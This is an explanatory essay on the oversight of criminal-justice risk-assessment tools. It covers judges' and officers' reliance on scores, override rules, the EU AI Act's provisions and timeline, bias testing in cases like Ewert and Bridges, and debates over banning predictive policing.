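Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite several experiments in which judges anchored on an irrelevant number, which suggests that experience does not fully protect them from this bias. In one study of bail decisions, a two-factor rule best described how about three-quarters of the participants decided, though judges say they weigh many factors. A risk score could easily become one of the two factors a busy judge uses. But these experiments did not test risk scores, so they show only that over-reliance is possible.

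In 2019 Jodi Viljoen and colleagues pooled 22 observational studies of what happened when agencies introduced risk tools. With a tool, the odds of incarceration were 37% lower and the odds of reoffending were 15% lower. With those reductions, an incarceration rate of 40% would fall to about 30%, and a reoffending rate of 30% would fall to about 27%.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small, but a tool that cut incarceration by 10 percentage points would be a major reform. The main weakness is the quality of the evidence. Viljoen and colleagues judged more than half of the studies to be at serious risk of bias and rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. An agency that buys a risk tool may also be hiring pretrial staff or trying to reduce its jail population for other reasons, and a simple before-and-after comparison would then attribute the effects of those changes to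 the tool. The Wisconsin trial avoided this problem and found no change in days spent in jail.

### Do judges rely on scores too much?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence "does not suggest over-reliance" and should ease fears of automation bias. They have good reasons. In every field study, judges often override the scores. Judges in Virginia used the scores less over time, whereas growing dependence should have led them to use the scores more. The scores have also had at most modest effects on outcomes.

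This is strong evidence that judges do not simply sign whatever the tool recommends, but much weaker evidence against automation bias in particular cases. A judge who overrides 30 scores in 100 may still accept most of the wrong ones, as Cal did in the invented example. The average effect can also be low when some judges ignore the score and others follow it closely.

Two of the findings suggest some over-reliance. In Dane County, a score of 5 made cash bail considerably more likely. If the PSA separated people as poorly there as Danser and colleagues suspect, the judges gave the score more weight than it deserved. In Virginia, people just above and just below the cut-off had nearly the same risk but received different sentences, because judges responded to a recommendation that turned a tiny difference in points into a large difference in treatment. The score's designers intended judges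 to respond to it, so this is not simply an error by the judges, but it shows that a category can influence sentences more than the underlying risk does.

None of these studies tested directly whether judges notice a faulty score. Researchers could do that by giving judges realistic files, some with a plausible error in the score, and checking whether the judges rejected the faulty scores more often than the correct ones. If the defendants were invented, no one would be jailed because of a deliberate error.

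### Police and probation staff work under different pressures

The trials in Wisconsin and Utah and the studies of Virginia and Kentucky all concern judges. A judge can usually hear arguments from both sides at some stage, and a defence lawyer can point out what a score leaves out. A police or probation officer often completes an assessment with no one present to argue the other way. If something goes wrong, the officer may also have to explain to a supervisor why they ignored a high score. Kent and colleagues warn that in serious cases staff may feel unable to depart from a tool even when they know something important that the tool does not take into account, such as a gang targeting the person.

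Workload also affects how people respond to a machine's advice, according to research on automation bias in other fields cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. Police officers in England and Wales who supervise people on the sex offenders register use a framework called ARMS. A national evaluation found that officers in some forces struggled to complete it to the required standard because of their caseloads. Probation staff have described OASys as "the worst tax form you've ever seen", and its length led some to disengage from it. An officer who rushes the form can enter wrong answers and then have little time to question the resulting score, in which case bad data and automation bias would reinforce each other.

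Some direct evidence of over-reliance comes from outside courts. Inspectors found that some British investigators treated a face search match as evidence, and Dutch probation trainers told staff that their own judgment was about as reliable as a coin toss. Neither example measures how often staff accept a wrong result, but together they are reason enough not to assume that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's reassurance about judges also applies to officers.

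With some tools, deference to a number is less of a concern than inconsistency between officers. Officers using ARMS assess six risk factors and five protective ones, such as stable relationships, and combine them with a statistical score to set a priority level. Kent and colleagues say that because officers decide how to weigh the factors, two officers can follow the rules and still give the same person different ratings.

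### Should overrides be harder?

The legal scholar Christopher Slobogin argues that staff should not adjust the result of a well-validated tool, mainly because people often override the score for facts it already includes. With the invented points table, for example, an officer who raises a client's rating because of a pending charge counts the charge twice. Kent and colleagues also cite a 2025 review of 31 studies, which found that risk tools were generally more accurate than people's unstructured judgment.

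Jean-Pierre Guay and Geneviève Parent found in 2018 that clinicians' overrides of a tool's risk ratings seemed to make it less accurate by every measure they used. Overrides that raised someone's rating predicted reoffending better than those that lowered it. If a higher rating also brought closer supervision, that could explain part of the difference, because closer supervision can itself add to recorded offending.

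Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, and his colleagues argue instead that a score should assist professional judgment rather than replace it, because no tool captures everything relevant about an individual. For example, a client with a high score may have had a stroke last week and be unable to walk. No developer would include such a rare fact among the inputs, but an officer who knows it has an excellent reason to ignore the score.

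Kent and colleagues propose a compromise that would always let staff override the tool, but only for circumstances it does not capture and with a written reason. This works well against double counting if staff know the tool's inputs. It would not stop the less skilled judges in Angelova and colleagues' study from giving weight to defendants' out-of-state addresses, because those were also outside the score. To justify an override, a fact must be relevant to the outcome as well as missing from the formula.

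Slobogin's argument also depends on the tool being "well-validated". The PSA had passed tests elsewhere, but in Dane County, following its recommendations alone would have led to worse decisions than the judges made. In the Netherlands, a strict rule against overrides would have passed every effect of OxRec's programming errors into the advice for courts. The argument is strongest for decisions meant to depend only on risk. It is weaker for sentencing, where a ban on overrides would have forced Virginia's judges to lock up more young people than they thought just.

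Judges cannot easily learn from experience whether they override scores well. If a judge releases someone against a score's advice and that person commits a serious offence, the newspapers may report it, but if a judge jails someone the score rated safe, nobody finds out whether that person would have come back to court. Kent and colleagues advise oversight committees to look particularly at overrides that lower a risk rating. Overrides that raise a rating need at least as much attention, because they can do serious harm without leaving any record of a mistake.

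## What must people be able to do for oversight to work?

A judge who can override a score still cannot correct a biased training label, discover that a formula has been swapped, or see that a tool misjudges one ethnic group. Those tasks require other powers, and must mostly be done by people who never meet the person being scored.

| Power | Who should hold it | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
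| Choose the purpose and the acceptable errors | A legislature, or an agency head who answers to one | Broward County based pretrial release on a score meant for parole |
| Depart from a score, with recorded reasons | The judge or officer handling the case | Dutch trainers told staff that their own judgment was like a coin toss |
| Inspect data, code and versions | Independent inspectors and defence experts | Dutch probation used a faulty formula for seven years |
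| Test results by group | The agency and an outside regulator | Britain's data regulator did not know that police face search was biased |
| Contest a score | The person with the score, and a lawyer | Glenn Rodríguez could not show how much a wrong answer had affected his score |
| Order retraining | The agency head, advised by a statistician | New York City left a pretrial tool unchanged from 2003 to 2020 |
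| Stop the tool | The agency head and a regulator | Dutch probation kept using OxRec for about seven months after inspectors reported errors |

### Deciding what a tool is for

A statistician can calculate how many people each threshold would wrongly flag, but has no special authority to decide how many needless nights in jail are worth one prevented burglary. An elected body should make that choice, or at least be able to reverse it, before an agency buys a tool. Kent and colleagues distinguish between those who develop a tool, those who decide to use it and the committees that oversee it, and note that these roles can overlap. If a police force's own analysts build a tool and then judge its performance, the force has little protection against their mistakes.

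Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 5*) or on their personality traits. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. The European Commission's *Recital 42* bases the ban on the presumption of innocence, which requires courts and police to judge people on what they have done. The recital's examples of unacceptable grounds include nationality, place of residence, level of debt and type of car.

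The ban is narrower than it sounds. It covers a police force that scores every resident on address, debts and car, and puts the hundred highest scorers on a watch list. It does not cover a tool that helps a detective assess a man whom witnesses saw leaving a burgled house, because the detective starts from verifiable facts about a particular crime. It also does not cover software that ranks streets. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban also excludes predictions of administrative offences, and the whole Act excludes national security.

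The Forum adds that a system that falls outside the ban still counts as "high-risk", a category with strict requirements for testing, documentation and oversight. This is true of scores that predict reoffending, but probably not of every crime forecast. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list of high-risk uses as exhaustive, and the list's entry on offending concerns particular people. A program that only ranks streets therefore seems to fall outside both the ban and the high-risk category, although it is the kind of tool most likely to create a feedback loop.

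The word "solely" creates a second gap. The Dutch inspectors wrote in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* that OxRec at first sight fits the definition of a banned system, since it uses profiling to predict crime. It escapes the ban because a member of staff makes the final assessment. To prevent abuse of this exception, guidelines summarised by the Forum require any additional elements in an assessment to be "real, substantial, and meaningful". If probation staff contributed little to the assessments, only a nominal human check kept OxRec outside the ban.

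### Departing from a score

Ben Green, who ran one of the laboratory experiments on risk scores with Yiling Chen, examined 41 policies from around the world in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Many allow an agency to use a risky algorithm on condition that a person supervises it. Green objects that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, because they cannot reliably tell good predictions from bad ones. The condition then protects nobody, but it makes the tool look safe enough to adopt. It also lets the vendor and the agency shift blame, since the vendor can say that the tool only gives advice and the agency can point to the officer who followed it.

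Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan before the agency could go ahead.

Kent and colleagues reply that the alternative to a tool is unaided human judgment, which has its own biases and is harder to measure. This is a good reason to test a tool before rejecting it, but it does not show that a human supervisor makes a faulty tool safe. The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price observe that people in such systems do more than catch errors. A judge who cannot spot a bad score can still hear a defendant, explain the sentence and take responsibility for it. Johann Laux, another legal scholar, accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and wants institutions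 designed to account for this, for instance through limited terms of office and group decisions.

None of these replies justifies a policy that treats the presence of a person as sufficient. Green's objection is weaker where the law also requires testing and inspection, as the AI Act does for high-risk systems. The Commission's draft is close to Green's view on classification. A human check can move a tool out of the banned category, but under the draft a developer cannot escape the high-risk category "simply by adding" a requirement for human involvement. A system that profiles people also cannot use the exemption for minor or preparatory tasks.

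The Act's rule on human oversight is Article 14. Under the text in European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to:

- understand its limits and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

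Article 14 requires more than a bare right to override, but it does not require anyone to measure whether overseers catch errors. Dutch probation staff could override OxRec, but they would not have learned from a warning about automation bias that programmers had swapped two formulas. Testing overseers with deliberately faulty scores would provide the kind of evidence Green asks for.

For remote biometric identification, which includes some police face recognition, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each reviewer catches half of the false matches, a quarter get through when the two judge independently, but half get through when the second always agrees with the first. EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities on the grounds that the requirement is disproportionate, so the second check may be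 missing where a false match can lead to an arrest.

Most of these rules do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements, originally due in August 2026, partly because the technical standards were late.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban on predicting crime solely from profiling |
| 27 July 2026 | Wider permission to use sensitive data to test for bias |
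| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules, including Article 14, for new systems in policing and justice |
| 2 August 2030 | The same rules for older systems that public authorities use |

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2026 as the date when enforcement of the ban starts. The amending regulation also weakened a duty to train staff. Organisations must now "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

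### Inspecting data, code and versions

Inspectors need the right to examine how a system works before anyone has proved that it is faulty, because the proof often can't be found without that access. The AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to document how they built and tested them. This may not help with criminal justice, because many risk scores are short regression formulas, and it is unresolved whether those legally count as AI.

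The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs such as predictions. Dutch probation argued that OxRec was not AI because it does not keep learning while in use. The inspectors replied that, under the definition, a system may adapt after deployment but does not have to. In their view, OxRec does infer, because a computer derived its weights from the Swedish prison data.

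Bijlsma and colleagues consider this reasoning plausible but not conclusive. The Commission's guidelines on the definition exclude very simple predictions, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. That exception does not seem to fit OxRec, which combines many factors in a way no rule of thumb could match. A better argument for excluding OxRec is that the computer calculated only the weights, whereas a neural network also learns much of the rule's form. A court could decide that a system that learns only weights does not infer.

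That distinction has problems too. Naive Bayes, a method common in spam filters, also just estimates weights within a fixed structure, yet computer scientists routinely call it machine learning. Bijlsma and colleagues note that whether a method is called machine learning often depends on the discipline and the purpose. Statisticians traditionally use models to explain relationships, while machine-learning researchers use them to predict new cases, which is also OxRec's purpose.

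The inspectors decided that the probation service's three simpler tools for sexual offence cases are not AI, because people devised their scoring rules. Bijlsma and colleagues find this unconvincing. The exception for human-made rules seems meant for software that sorts or filters a database, and these tools are also based on statistical research. However, a tool that staff fill in on paper cannot be an AI system, because the definition requires a machine.

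A broad definition would bring ordinary statistics in schools, banks and hospitals closer to the Act's scope, while a narrow one would leave out scores that can affect a person's liberty, in a field the Act lists as high-risk. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice will have to settle the matter. The broad reading makes more sense for people facing a sentence, because a wrong score does the same harm whichever method produced it. A narrow reading might also let an agency avoid the Act by rounding its model's weights and printing them on a paper form.

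This dispute matters less where national or state rules cover any formula an agency uses. The Dutch inspectors read OxRec's code without relying on the AI Act. A 2019 Idaho law covers pretrial risk tools of every kind. It opens the records behind them to the public, lets defendants see the calculations for their own scores, and prevents developers from using trade secrecy to block disclosure in a criminal case.

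### Testing results by group

Someone reviewing one case cannot see a difference between groups, however careful they are. In the earlier example of two invented groups of probation clients, the score wrongly flagged 31% of the people in one group who were not rearrested, and 14% in the other. An officer with 20 such clients from each group in a year would expect about six wrong flags in the first group and three in the second. But even if the score treated the groups identically, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more about a third of the time. She would need roughly ten years of cases to be confident that the gap was real, and she would have to learn whether each client was rearrested.

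The probation service could detect the difference in wrong flags in an afternoon. With 2,000 such clients from each group, it would find about 620 wrong flags in one group and 280 in the other, a gap too large to be chance. So the power to check for it has to belong to an institution with records of scores, outcomes and ethnicity.

European agencies have often avoided collecting the last of these. The 2026 regulation makes collection easier by allowing agencies that use high-risk systems, as well as developers, to process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data would not be enough, restrict access and delete the data afterwards. Developers of high-risk systems also have a duty to look for bias, but for agencies the regulation "does not create any obligation" to test. Equality bodies gain a stronger right to documents held by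 the authorities that enforce the Act, but they can obtain test results only if someone has carried out a test.

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences for murder and attempted murder, went to court to challenge five psychological and statistical tools that the Correctional Service of Canada used to assess his risk. Developers had created and tested the tools mainly on non-Indigenous people. The Service had known since 2000 of concerns that they might be less accurate for Indigenous prisoners, but had not done the research to check.

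In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled by seven votes to two that the Service had broken its statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to keep information about prisoners "as accurate, up to date and complete as possible". The duty covered test results as well as facts such as a prisoner's age. But Ewert lost his constitutional claims because the evidence did not show that the tools overestimated Indigenous people's risk. The court told the Service to research the tools' accuracy, and said it might have to stop using them on Indigenous prisoners if they proved much less accurate for that group than for others.

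The practical results have been mixed. Seung Lee, Karl Hanson and Julie Blais reported in 2020 that Static-99R, an updated version of one of the tools, still distinguished riskier from less risky Indigenous men, though less accurately than it did among white men. Canada's auditor general found in 2022 that the Service was still placing Indigenous and Black prisoners in higher security at disproportionate rates. Staff contributed to this by overriding a different tool, the Custody Rating Scale. They raised up to 53% of its minimum-security placements for Indigenous women to a higher level, compared with 27% for other women. Validating the scale would not have corrected these overrides, so an agency has to test both scores and final decisions for differences between groups.

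The same problem exists in the Netherlands, where probation staff use Static-99R with two related tools. The inspectors found that the only Dutch test of Static-99R used data from 1995 to 2002, and that nobody had tested the other two on a Dutch population.

An English court reached a similar conclusion about live face recognition in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020). British public bodies have a legal duty to consider how their policies affect different groups. The Court of Appeal held that the force had breached this duty because it never satisfied itself that the software was free of racial or sex bias. The vendor had refused, for commercial reasons, to disclose its training data, but the court did not accept this as an excuse. Neither Ewert nor Edward Bridges had to prove discrimination to win, because each court held the agency responsible for finding out whether its tools discriminated.

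### Contesting a score in court and on the street

A sentencing judge has to justify the punishment for a particular person and offence. A risk score describes people with similar records, so it may bear on public safety but does not show what the defendant deserves. A higher court can examine the judge's written reasons on appeal. To respond to a score, a defendant must be told that the judge saw one and be given its inputs, weights and version. In Loomis, the Wisconsin Supreme Court did not require disclosure of the weights. A defendant also needs a lawyer with enough time and money to use the information.

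The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affects them. This could help at a sentencing hearing, where the decision is formal and the person knows about it.

Officers on the street decide within minutes or seconds, usually without giving written reasons, and there may be no hearing afterwards. A person who is stopped and released may never learn that software was involved. The right to override an alert is of little use to an officer who has no other information and no time to check it. Most oversight of policing therefore has to happen beforehand, through rules about when officers may use a tool, or afterwards, through logs that an outsider can audit. In *Bridges*, the court found that police had too much discretion over whom to put on the watch list and where to place the cameras.

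Robert Williams's 2024 settlement with Detroit produced rules that do not depend on an officer noticing that a face search match looks wrong. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face search result, or go straight from such a result to a photo line-up. The city also agreed to audit earlier cases in which police had used face search to obtain arrest warrants.

National laws in Britain and the United States protect people less completely than the AI Act would. In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets police automate significant decisions if they inform the person affected, hear their objections and provide human review. Those safeguards apply only where no person was meaningfully involved in the decision. They do not apply if an officer considers a score and then decides, so the protection depends heavily on how strictly regulators interpret "meaningfully".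 Bridges's case rested on older privacy, data protection and equality laws, which still apply.

The United States has no general law on the subject. In April 2025 the White House told federal agencies to test high-impact AI before use, monitor it, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal, and to stop using any system that did not comply. High-impact uses include risk assessments of individuals and crime forecasts. But senior officials can grant waivers, and the instructions do not bind state courts or local police, who handle most American criminal cases. In those cases protection depends on state law, so a defendant in Idaho can see a calculation that a defendant in Wisconsin could not.

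Rules about language models in court are stricter on some points. In 2025 the High Court of Kerala, in India, prohibited the state's district courts from using AI to reach findings or judgments. It also required them to keep a record, which someone else could inspect, of each use of an AI tool and how a person checked the result. Judicial guidance in England and Wales creates no such record. It allows judges to use AI for some tasks but holds them personally responsible for whatever they issue in their own name.

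### Retraining and stopping

An agency needs to decide in advance what will count as a sign of drift. The invented probation service could add up its clients' predicted probabilities each year and compare the total with the number of rearrests. If 1,000 clients have an average score of 30%, it should expect about 300 rearrests. If police rearrest only 200, the predictions are 50% too high. A written rule could require a review whenever the gap exceeds 20%. It should not require automatic retraining, because supervision may have prevented the offences that would have led to the other 100 rearrests.

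Many agencies lack people who can do the analysis that the review requires. A national body could do it for all of these agencies. It would also need the authority to reject new data, for instance after a change in police practice.

The AI Act's transitional rules could unintentionally discourage retraining. A public authority has until August 2030 to make an older system comply, but it loses that grace period if the system's design changes significantly after 2 December 2027. If retraining counts as such a change, an authority might delay it to keep the later deadline.

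Article 14's stop button suits a system that acts by itself, but to stop using a risk score, staff mainly need to be able to do their work without it. The Dutch inspectors thought it logical to repair all of OxRec's defects as soon as possible, or to suspend it if repairs would take long. The probation service warned that suspension would badly disrupt its work. An agency with no fallback can feel unable to stop a tool even when it has the legal right to. Agencies should therefore prepare a fallback before they start using a tool, and occasionally practise working with the fallback.

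A regulator outside the agency should also have this power. When British police chiefs reversed their stricter threshold for face searches, the data regulator did not know about the bias. If the law had required the chiefs to report the test results and any change of threshold, the regulator could have demanded a justification or ordered them to stop.

### Should some tools be banned?

Supporters of bans argue that oversight cannot remedy some faults. Inspectors cannot recover crimes that police never recorded, and an officer can assess whether a stranger will offend only by judging him by what similar people have done. In 2020, more than 2,000 scholars signed a letter against research that uses criminal justice statistics to predict criminality. Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol began, banned predictive policing the same year.

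Bernard Harcourt, a legal scholar, argued in *Against Prediction* (2007) that acting on even accurate predictions can increase crime. Suppose two groups of 10,000 people commit 800 and 400 offences a year, and police move patrols from the second group to the first. If the first group responds little to policing, perhaps because its members have few other ways to earn money, its offences might fall only to 780. If the second group responds more strongly to the loss of patrols, its offences might rise to 450. Total offences would then rise from 1,200 to 1,230, even though each patrol finds more crime. The total could just as well fall if the first group responds more strongly, and police rarely know which group does. Harcourt's argument shows that a high success rate in finding crime is not evidence that patrols reduce it, though it does not show that forecasts usually fail.

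Kent and colleagues argue that risk assessment tools should be regulated rather than banned, because an imperfect tool is often better than none. Police, judges and prisons have to assess risk somehow, and a ban would leave the decision to people whose reasoning is harder to inspect. A published score can be tested and corrected, and may give a judge evidence to justify releasing someone. One of the group, Seena Fazel, helped develop OxRec, though they chose case studies in which none of them had a vested interest.

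The 2025 review comparing tools with unstructured judgment supports them directly, but a well-known Israeli study they also cite is weaker evidence. It found that parole decisions were more favourable after a meal break, which could suggest that hungry judges are harsher. Critics have pointed out that the order of cases was not random, and that prisoners without lawyers tended to come last before a break.

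The two sides disagree much less when they discuss particular tools. A short formula for predicting missed court dates, which a court uses to release more people, has a fairly reliable label, and a lawyer can check the arithmetic. Every power in the table is possible for this tool if somebody pays for it. For a secret list of residents whom police expect to offend, the label comes from police activity, the people on the list do not know they are on it, and nobody hears their objections. Rules could give an inspector access to the list, but people could contest it only if they were told about it, and police will usually say that telling them defeats the purpose.

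Green's option, which falls between a ban and permission, is to forbid a tool until the agency has shown that it works and that someone can oversee it. This would be expensive for a small county, which might have to rely on trials conducted elsewhere, even though a tool may not perform as well in a new place, as Dane County found with the PSA. But it would put the burden of finding out whether a tool works on the agency that wants it. At present much of that burden falls on people like Ewert, who first raised his complaint about the tools in 2000 and won his case 18 years later.
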